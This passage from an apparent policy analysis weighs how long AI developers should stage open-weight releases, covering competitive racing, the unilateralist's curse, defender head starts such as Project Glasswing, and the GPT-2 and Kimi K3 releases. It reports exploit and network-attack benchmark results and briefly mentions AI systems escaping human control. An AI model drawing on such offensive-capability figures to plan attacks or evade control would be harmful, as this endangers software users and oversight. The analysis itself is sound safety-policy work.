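Unlike in a patent race, the second company can also publish its weights, but how quickly it does so matters in the same way. A developer that expects a rival to catch up within two weeks, as Moonshot did after GLM-5.1, has little reason to skip a three-month stage for the sake of the lead alone. In Qi's model, by contrast, the first to release keeps 70% of the market however soon the second follows, so even a one-day lead is worth having and the two developers can't both wait unless something binds them to it.

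### Would a compulsory delay backfire?

Governments could require every developer to wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it. Qi claims that any such rule makes matters worse. In Qi's analysis, development stops at the announcement. Developers supposedly respond to the rule by moving the announcement earlier by the full length of the wait, so the release date stays the same and the public gets a worse model.

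The preprint's own equations don't support this. Suppose the compulsory wait is 0.19, half of 0.38. Qi has the first developer announcing at 0.19, when quality is about 0.17. That developer would earn 0.12, compared with 0.21 if it let its rival go first. The wait reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same proportion, so they are still equal at 0.38. Qi's appendix derives this condition but then subtracts the wait from 0.38. The first developer should announce at 0.38, as before, and release the same model at 0.57. Society loses only from the postponement, by about 2% here.

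If developers could keep working during the wait, they would announce 0.19 earlier and release the same model on the same date as before, so the delay would not improve quality, contrary to Qi's claim. A rule of this kind would affect the release only if the wait were longer than 0.38.

A more basic reason not to apply the result to model weights is that the developers in Qi's model know from the start exactly how harmful an AI model will be at each date, so nobody learns about risk during a delay. Qi also assumes that better AI models are safer, but a more capable model with open weights can give attackers more help.

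In a brief extension, a developer can release narrowly, observe a signal about risk and then decide how far to expand. Qi argues that developers will use fewer and shorter stages as the advantage of going first grows. This is plausible, but the extension lets the developer withdraw the model after bad news, so it describes hosted access better than published weights.

### Were recent releases timed to rivals?

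The clearest statement of a wish to preempt rivals is an email Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. OpenAI didn't release such a model at the time, and its open-weight gpt-oss came out nearly three years later.

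Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weaker. In February 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to its R1 model, in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible. The report, which relies on people familiar with the company, is decent evidence that DeepSeek was in a hurry, but the sources didn't name a rival release that DeepSeek was trying to beat.

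A year later, Reuters (2026) described other Chinese companies "scrambling" to release models before DeepSeek's V4, hoping to steal the spotlight or at least avoid being caught off guard again. These motives are the reporter's account, and the report covers new models in general, not only those with open weights. The Lunar New Year could also explain the timing, since Chinese technology companies treat it as a deadline for launching products, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026). Fortune (2025) had reported a similar burst of releases before the previous year's holiday, which analysts suspected the companies had coordinated.

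If companies did rush to beat V4, they rushed more than they needed to. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported that DeepSeek released only a preview, and not until 24 April. That was ten weeks after the Reuters article, almost long enough for a three-month stage. A developer that gives up a stage because of a rumour may gain nothing by doing so.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for ten days before publishing its weights. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and that demand had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers after three days. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot had a reason to publish quickly even without a rival. Soon afterwards, Alibaba previewed its Qwen3.8 model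 and said it would publish the weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes Alibaba as "hot on Moonshot AI's heels". The order of events fits a race, but it also fits two companies happening to finish at about the same time.

None of these cases is a documented example of a developer cutting a safety stage short because of a rival. Competition probably affects release dates, but there is no public record of how much it has reduced testing.

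### When the most optimistic developer decides

One rival's release can defeat the others' caution even if none of them cares about market share. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who each want to do what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. Even if the action is harmful, anyone who overestimates its value enough will take it, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

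Let p be the chance that one person wrongly thinks the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N people does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance p that any one person acts is 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

In the running example, suppose five developers have equivalent models and each runs the hosted stage, with independent results. If each publishes unless its own stage raises an alarm, a dangerous model stays private only if all five stages raise alarms. The developers could instead share their results and agree on a common rule for publishing.

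| Who decides | Dangerous models withheld | Harmless models withheld | Value of the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with no rivals | 50% | 5% | 15.5 |
| Five developers, each alone | 3% | almost none | 1.3 |
| Five developers, withholding after three alarms | 50% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| Five developers, withholding after two alarms | 81% | 2.3% | 30.5 |

Sharing results does more than undo the damage from competition, because five tests provide more evidence than one. A majority vote, which needs three alarms, does well, but stopping everyone after two is better here because false alarms are rare enough. As with repeated stages, the gain shrinks if the developers miss the same dangers. If their results always matched, the curse would also disappear, since no developer would be more optimistic than the rest.

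Developers that can't share results can still become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else has decided against it, because their own choice matters only in that case. In one of their calculations, where the action's true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. A developer about to publish the first open model of its kind should likewise ask why others with similar models haven't. The reason may not be danger, since many companies keep weights private to make money.

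Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that acting alone seems to have done good in some cases. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past because other pressures held people back too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes a more favourable view of acting alone. The pressures against releasing model weights differ by company. A firm that earns its money from hosted access may already be too reluctant to publish, while one seeking attention for its open models may be too eager, so the warning against acting alone matters more for the second firm.

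### Agreeing to wait

If developers agree to wait together, none falls behind the others by waiting. In Qi's numerical example, two developers that both release at time 2.40 earn 0.358 each, compared with 0.215 when they race. But either could earn 0.50 by releasing just before the other. The agreement holds only if others can detect a breach and the developer that breaks it would lose more than 0.14 through a fine, lost customers or retaliation in later releases.

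A promise by one company lacks that protection. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Qi calls this direct confirmation of the theory. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that Anthropic gave competition as a reason, but the commitment covered hosted models, and Anthropic may also have had other reasons for the change.

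In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues present this kind of agreement as a way to lift the unilateralist's curse. AI developers could lose customers and investors by waiting, so they would probably find a similar moratorium harder to keep.

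A shared standard could specify the evidence a developer needs before releasing a model's weights, instead of a fixed number of months to wait. For example, every developer might have to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and share any alarming results with the other developers before release. A developer that already had good evidence could then release immediately, and nobody would gain by skipping the tests. Qi also prefers standards to delays, but notes that the European Union has struggled to define precise technical standards, and that a vague one may amount to a delay.

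Standards also apply only within the countries that adopt them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when each country follows only its own laws, the most permissive country decides for the rest. This is especially true of weights, which people can download from anywhere. An agreement doesn't have to include every developer, though. If the closest outside developer is four months from an equivalent model, the members can finish a three-month stage first. If that developer is two months away, they need to bring it into the agreement or accept a shorter stage.

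## Waiting so that defenders can prepare

Even a developer that is certain to publish can have a reason to wait. Suppose that in the running example no new evidence is coming, but a delay would let hospitals and software companies fix enough weaknesses to cut the damage from a dangerous release from 400 points to 300. Publishing after the delay is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60

before any delay loss, which is 10 more than publishing now. The delay is worthwhile if it destroys less than 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%, of the release's value. If only the benefits fade, the limit is 11.1%.

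If the developer also runs the hosted stage during the same delay, following its results is worth 0.855 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 70.5, or 20.5 more than publishing now. This gain is less than the sum of the gains from learning alone (15.5) and preparation alone (10), because the stage already keeps half of the dangerous models private and preparation reduces harm only from the other half.

Preparation can also make it worth releasing weights that a developer would otherwise withhold. If defences reduce the damage to 300, the probability of danger above which the developer should withhold the weights rises from 20% to 25%. A developer who puts that probability at 22% should withhold the weights today but release them once the defences are in place.

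The 100 points have to be damage that the delay itself prevents, since defenders would also prepare after an immediate release. Suppose hospitals need six months to replace vulnerable equipment, and attackers who have the model do 50 points of damage a month until the equipment is replaced. A three-month delay saves 150 points if the hospitals start work now, but nothing if they wait until the weights come out. Even if the hospitals start now, the delay saves only 50 points if attackers find an equally good substitute after one month.

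### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and further harm follows. Withholding weights acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three.

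In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy).

They argue for adaptation partly because restrictions become harder to maintain as training costs fall. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that restricts every model above a fixed level of ability therefore has to cover more and more people.

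Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the same trend. She compares permanent restriction to controlling uranium in a world where a bomb needs less of it every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She proposes instead that we make good use of the "adaptation buffer", the limited time between when we learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it.

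Toner suggests lengthening a buffer either by delaying wide availability, as a stage does, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Earlier forecasts cause no delay loss, because nobody has to wait for the weights. If a developer can warn hospitals three months before it finishes a model, the hospitals get as much time to prepare as they would from a three-month stage.

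She doubts that the buffers will always be long enough. Several new threats might arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Companies that run critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Her list of preparations includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, but she describes it as a sketch by a non-expert. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with them.

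### Deadlines for software flaws

Software security has a smaller version of this timing problem. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard model of how long to wait, which comes from Arora, Telang and Xu (2008). In that model, a coordinator chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the maker chooses when to ship a patch. The best deadline is short enough to push the maker to write a patch but leaves it enough time to do so.

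Suppose a company could patch a flaw in 60 days but would take 200 if left alone, because most of the harm falls on its customers. A 90-day disclosure deadline would get the patch out 110 days sooner, but a 30-day deadline would reveal the flaw to attackers a month before a patch could be ready. In practice, 90 days with a possible 30-day extension became the industry norm.

Announcing a date for publishing model weights can also help, since defenders may put off the work if they don't know when the weights will come out. An announced date does no harm to a release stage meant for preparation, but it defeats the purpose of one meant to produce evidence of misuse, because attackers can wait for the weights.

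Disclosure deadlines protect people only if attackers don't already know the flaw, can't rediscover it before the maker patches it, and can't work out an attack from the patch before users install it. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks on Firefox from Mozilla's published fixes. The comparison with model releases is also imperfect because one company can usually patch its own product, while no single organisation can prepare a whole society for a new model.

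### Giving defenders the model first

Landolt and colleagues model a developer that gives defenders a new AI model some weeks before attackers get it. Each week, the defender can try one step: finding a flaw, writing a patch, testing it or shipping it. The attacker can try to find the flaw, build an attack or carry it out, and can also study a shipped patch to work out what the flaw was. The chance that a step succeeds depends on which AI model each side has.

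A step with a weekly chance κ of success takes 1 ÷ κ weeks on average, and shipping always takes one week. Adding up these times for a single flaw gives the last two rows of this table.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of finding the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of building an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Weekly chance of writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Weekly chance of testing it successfully | 29% | 37% |
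| Average weeks until an attack is ready | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Average weeks until a patch ships | 13.2 | 10.2 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attack is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it, the patch ships about a week and a half before the attack is ready. Users then take up to nine more weeks to install the patch, based on industry averages.

In the full model, when attackers and defenders both move from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent but the defenders' total losses barely change, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. (One unit is a week of damage from a completely unpatched flaw.) If attackers stay on Opus 4.6 while defenders use Mythos Preview, the losses fall to 9.5 units. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for defenders in this case is 24 weeks.

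The 24-week figure shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes software with two flaws. With one flaw it falls to 12 weeks, and real products can have hundreds. The figure also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues couldn't measure. They chose a value from the range where the best head start, for a hypothetical pair of models, is neither zero nor the maximum. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise duration.

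The success rates are also guesses by a language model. Landolt and colleagues gave test results for each AI model to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it to estimate the rates while playing each of five roles, including malware analyst and compliance officer. When they varied the rates to reflect the disagreement among the five roles, early access for defenders remained best in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview. But one model may make the same mistake in all five roles, so this result is weak evidence that the rates are right.

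Attackers in the model also can't get a substitute during the head start. If one arrived at a random time, after 5.5 months on average (the figure used earlier), there would be a 63% chance that attackers had it before the 168 days ended.

Defenders need an incentive to use the time that a delay gives them. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one. Early access to the model lets the bank search first, and the bank's liability for harm determines how hard it searches.

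Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start lets the bank do more of its work while the attacker is shut out, which makes stronger liability more useful. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. But if delay is costly, a short head start with partial liability can be better than a long one with full liability. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small. They also involve only one bank and one attacker, whereas a flaw in widely used software exposes thousands of organisations that can't repair it themselves.

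### The chance that defenders finish in time

The formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is simpler. Commey supposes that selected defenders get the model now and everyone else gets it after a window of τ years. Defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ, so they take 1 ÷ μ years on average, and λ is again the sophisticated attackers' substitution rate. The chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

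μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, deployment is slow, at a rate of 0.5 a year, and substitution is fast, at 4 a year. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.5 ÷ 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 11%. The table compares this with Commey's illustrative rates and with defenders who are much faster than in the first case.

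| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 74% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, even an unlimited window would hardly help, but doubling the speed of deployment would raise the one-year figure from 11% to 20%. A developer facing fast attackers should therefore focus on helping defenders work faster rather than on lengthening the delay.

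Waiting may not be justified even if the defenders have at least a 50% chance of success. Suppose a three-month delay loses 16% of the release's value, as it would if the model's usefulness halved every year. At Commey's illustrative rates, the delay would break even only if success reduced the damage in the running example by about 226 of the 400 points. The actual loss from delay would be somewhat smaller, because the selected defenders can use the model in the meantime.

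The formula treats all defenders as one group that either finishes preparing or doesn't. It leaves out patches that don't work, defenders who never get access, and leaks by those who do. A developer could reduce the risk of leaks by giving defenders hosted access instead of copies of the weights.

In Commey's wider comparison of policies, a defender-first window was best in 31% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44%. At the illustrative values, the window was narrowly the best policy, and its best length was 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

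### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried a large-scale defender-first release. It gave selected organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not offer the model to the public. The weights stayed private, but the programme shows what defenders can do with a head start.

The clearest success was at Mozilla. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, so the model helped by finding them faster. Mozilla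 could put the fixes into a single release because it controls Firefox's code and updates.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Fixing them was much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

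Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of flaws of every severity in open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), so Anthropic had reported only about one in seven. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard and the ledger already differed in September, when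 the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202.

The number of findings overstates the achievement. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also describes the case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where only one of five reported findings was a real vulnerability. The number of known patches probably understates the achievement, because projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't count what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

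The best evidence on large companies comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). It compares 13 organisations that had early access to the model with Chinese companies that couldn't get it, using records of all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026. Relative to the Chinese companies, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had specialised in these organisations' software moved much of their effort to other companies' code, which may have made that code safer too.

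The share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share could have fallen because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody attacked. So the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, but Mosk's results don't show that attacks became rarer. The main benefit may come later, when attackers have equally good models but the flaws they could have found with them have already been fixed.

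None of these sources shows how many users have installed the patches. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and the model by Landolt and colleagues allows another nine weeks for installation. Together these take 77 days, so a three-month stage can protect all users only from flaws that maintainers learn of in the stage's first two weeks. After seven months, Anthropic still hadn't reported most of its findings to maintainers.

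### How to tell whether preparation is working

Misuse counts can't show whether a head start is working. Attackers don't have the model yet, so misuse should be low even if defenders do nothing. An increase might mean attackers have found a substitute, which would be a reason to end the delay.

A developer should instead estimate how much less damage the release would do now than when the delay began. For software flaws, that depends on how many have been found and patched, and how many of the patches users have installed. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would use, software makers patch 60% of those, and users install half of the patches. That removes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of the flaws. If damage falls in proportion, it drops by 96 points, close to the 100 assumed at the start of this section.

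If software makers patch only 12%, as open-source projects had by November, the damage falls by only 19 points. That adds 1.9 points to the expected value of the running example, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loss is no more than 3.7%. Even this may be optimistic, because a company that fixes nine of its ten flaws may still suffer a break-in through the tenth.

Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than a fixed date. The release can then happen sooner if defenders finish early. But without a deadline, defenders have less pressure to finish, and slow ones could postpone the release indefinitely. A developer can also set a latest release date and reassess each month whether further preparation is worth the delay. In the running example, if the model's usefulness halves every year, each month of delay has to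 cut the damage from a dangerous release by about 30 points to be worthwhile.

### When defenders waste the time

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI capabilities gains a few months at most, and that the US government has done little to prepare. Preparation requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to act, while the president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They think this makes restriction tempting even when it achieves less than preparation.

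They also give an example of defenders doing well without a head start. Automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people long before language models did, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them well, partly because they had better access to their own systems. This example seems to conflict with Landolt and colleagues' finding that giving both sides the same model doesn't help defenders.

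The disagreement depends largely on how quickly defenders can install a patch once a vulnerability is discovered. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, AI's speed at writing and testing patches affects defenders' losses more than any other AI capability. A company that can repair its own servers within a day may gain from having the same tools as its attackers, but a hospital that must wait for a volunteer to write a patch and then for a supplier to deliver it needs the head start more.

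The developer can account for the chance that the time will be wasted, which reduces the value of a delay. If there is only a 50% chance that defenders will make the 100-point improvement, waiting adds 5 points instead of 10, and the largest delay loss it can offset falls from 16.7% to 9.1%. Preparation is not a reason to wait if nobody has a plan to use the time.

Project Glasswing suggests that defenders use the time if they have access to the model and enough staff to act on what it finds. Mozilla and many of the large companies that Mosk studied did so. Volunteer maintainers had much more trouble keeping up, and a longer delay will do little for them unless someone also helps with repairs. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Since repair soon became the bottleneck, spending more of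 that money on people to check reports and write patches would probably have protected users sooner.

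## What two staged releases revealed

Two releases show how developers have used the time between stages. In 2019 OpenAI published three smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model, which came out 264 days after the announcement. In 2026 Moonshot AI offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights.

As far as anyone knows, neither release led to a catastrophe, but a harmless outcome is weak evidence of a good decision. In the running example, a developer that puts the chance of danger at 30% should withhold the weights, but if it publishes them anyway, nothing bad happens 70% of the time. Suppose careful developers publish only models with a 5% chance of danger, while reckless ones publish models with a 40% chance. If someone starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either kind, a harmless release should raise their estimate that it was careful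 from 50% to only 61%. It is more useful to ask what each developer could have learned while it waited, and whether it would have acted on what it learned.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest version, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse.

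| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI didn't plan the 264 days in advance. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI first decided not to release the full model, and adopted a staged release only in May.

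Four research organisations had access to the larger models before the public did, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface that generated text for them. Much of the evidence about the full model came from these partners and from OpenAI's own laboratory, so OpenAI could have gathered it without publishing any weights. The smaller releases added a chance to see how the public used the models.

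### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions, starting every story from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

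The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many readers explained mistakes away, and none of them said they thought a machine had written the story.

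OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. This was a sensible use of marginal risk, since anyone could already download the 774-million version. But the larger increase had come with the 774-million version itself, which OpenAI had published in August, before Kreps and McCain finished this study. Their previous study, which used hand-picked stories, had found a similar pattern, with readers judging about 66% of the 355-million version's stories credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can approve a large total increase in small steps.

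Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and collected about 50 long outputs from each version. They compared the most distinctive words in the outputs and had a program sort the texts by topic. Both methods separated the outputs largely by ideology. The imitation was sometimes inaccurate. For example, the white supremacist version produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts summarised such arguments in order to refute them.

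OpenAI's best detector distinguished the full GPT-2 model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, on a test in which half the samples came from GPT-2. Most text that people read online in 2019 did not come from GPT-2, so a larger share of the detector's flags would have been wrong. If GPT-2 had written 100 of 10,000 articles and the detector erred 5% of the time in either direction, it would have correctly flagged 95 articles and wrongly flagged 495, so only 16% of the flagged articles would have been machine-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A simpler detection method fell to 76% accuracy after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which suggests that someone trying to avoid detection could often have succeeded.

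### What would have stopped the release

In August OpenAI said it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan. The Middlebury researchers then showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI published the full model anyway.

That may have been reasonable, because people could already fine-tune the three smaller versions, so withholding the largest would have prevented little of this misuse. But OpenAI never said how bad a finding would have to be to stop the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners' work had a real chance of changing the decision. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for better ways to do it.

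OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the February publicity, but this had declined by May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had seen nobody writing code to do it. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse" and admitted that it could not be aware of all threats.

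The largest gap in OpenAI's monitoring was governments and other well-resourced groups. OpenAI considered these the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but thought specialists were better equipped to track them. This gap matters less for the release decision because Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, who are also the easiest to observe on public forums. OpenAI was therefore watching roughly the people its delay could hold back, although it would have missed anyone who didn't post publicly.

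### Two students build their own

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size copy. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published one. *OpenGPT-2* describes the two as master's students with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted published code from Grover, a similar model built to generate and detect fake news. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they assembled their own from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 to rent. On most datasets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

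They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also argued that withholding the model hurt defenders, because language models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The evidence for this second criticism is mixed. In May OpenAI had published sample outputs from all four versions, so researchers could train a detector on the full model's writing without having its weights. OpenAI built its 95% detector on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and found that it worked better than a detector built on a similar-sized version of GPT-2. But studying fine-tuned copies of the full model did require the weights, and fine-tuning was one of the things that made detection fail.

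Once the copy was out, withholding the original could prevent very little, but OpenAI still waited more than two months. In November it explained that it had kept to its plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. That reason concerns future models. Whatever OpenAI learned from misuse reports or partner studies in those months, it could have done little to stop people from obtaining a model of this size.

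Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging wasn't particularly useful for such an easily copied model but might set a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment". The staged release seems to have had little effect as a precedent for open weights, since Casper and colleagues found no staged deployment among the popular open models they reviewed.

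Better communication might have shown sooner how long the delay could work. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had progressed in replicating the model. Before the February announcement, it hadn't known whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish something similar, so it was choosing the length of the delay without an estimate of the substitution rate.

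Society probably lost little from the delay. If the full model's usefulness halved every two years, a 264-day wait would have lost about 22% of the value the model added to what people already had. But from August that added value was small, since readers found the full model's stories barely more credible than those of the 774-million-parameter version. Programmers were already using GPT-2 to complete code, and Grammarly had published research on using it to correct grammar. The similarity between the two largest versions reduced what was lost by waiting, and it also made the full release look safer.

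### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access the same day and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company was settling technical details with open-source maintainers and with firms that would run the model for others, to make the rollout smoother. The post attaches no safety condition to the date. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

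Hosted access let outsiders examine the full model quickly. Within a day, Artificial Analysis (2026) had published results for its general abilities. On a test of factual knowledge, the model answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for Moonshot's earlier K2.6.

Testing Kimi K3's hacking skills took a week. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never produced a full exploit, while the most capable models produced one for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

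The evaluators also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network described earlier. The model completed the whole 32-step attack once, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

### How much 0 of 41 rules out

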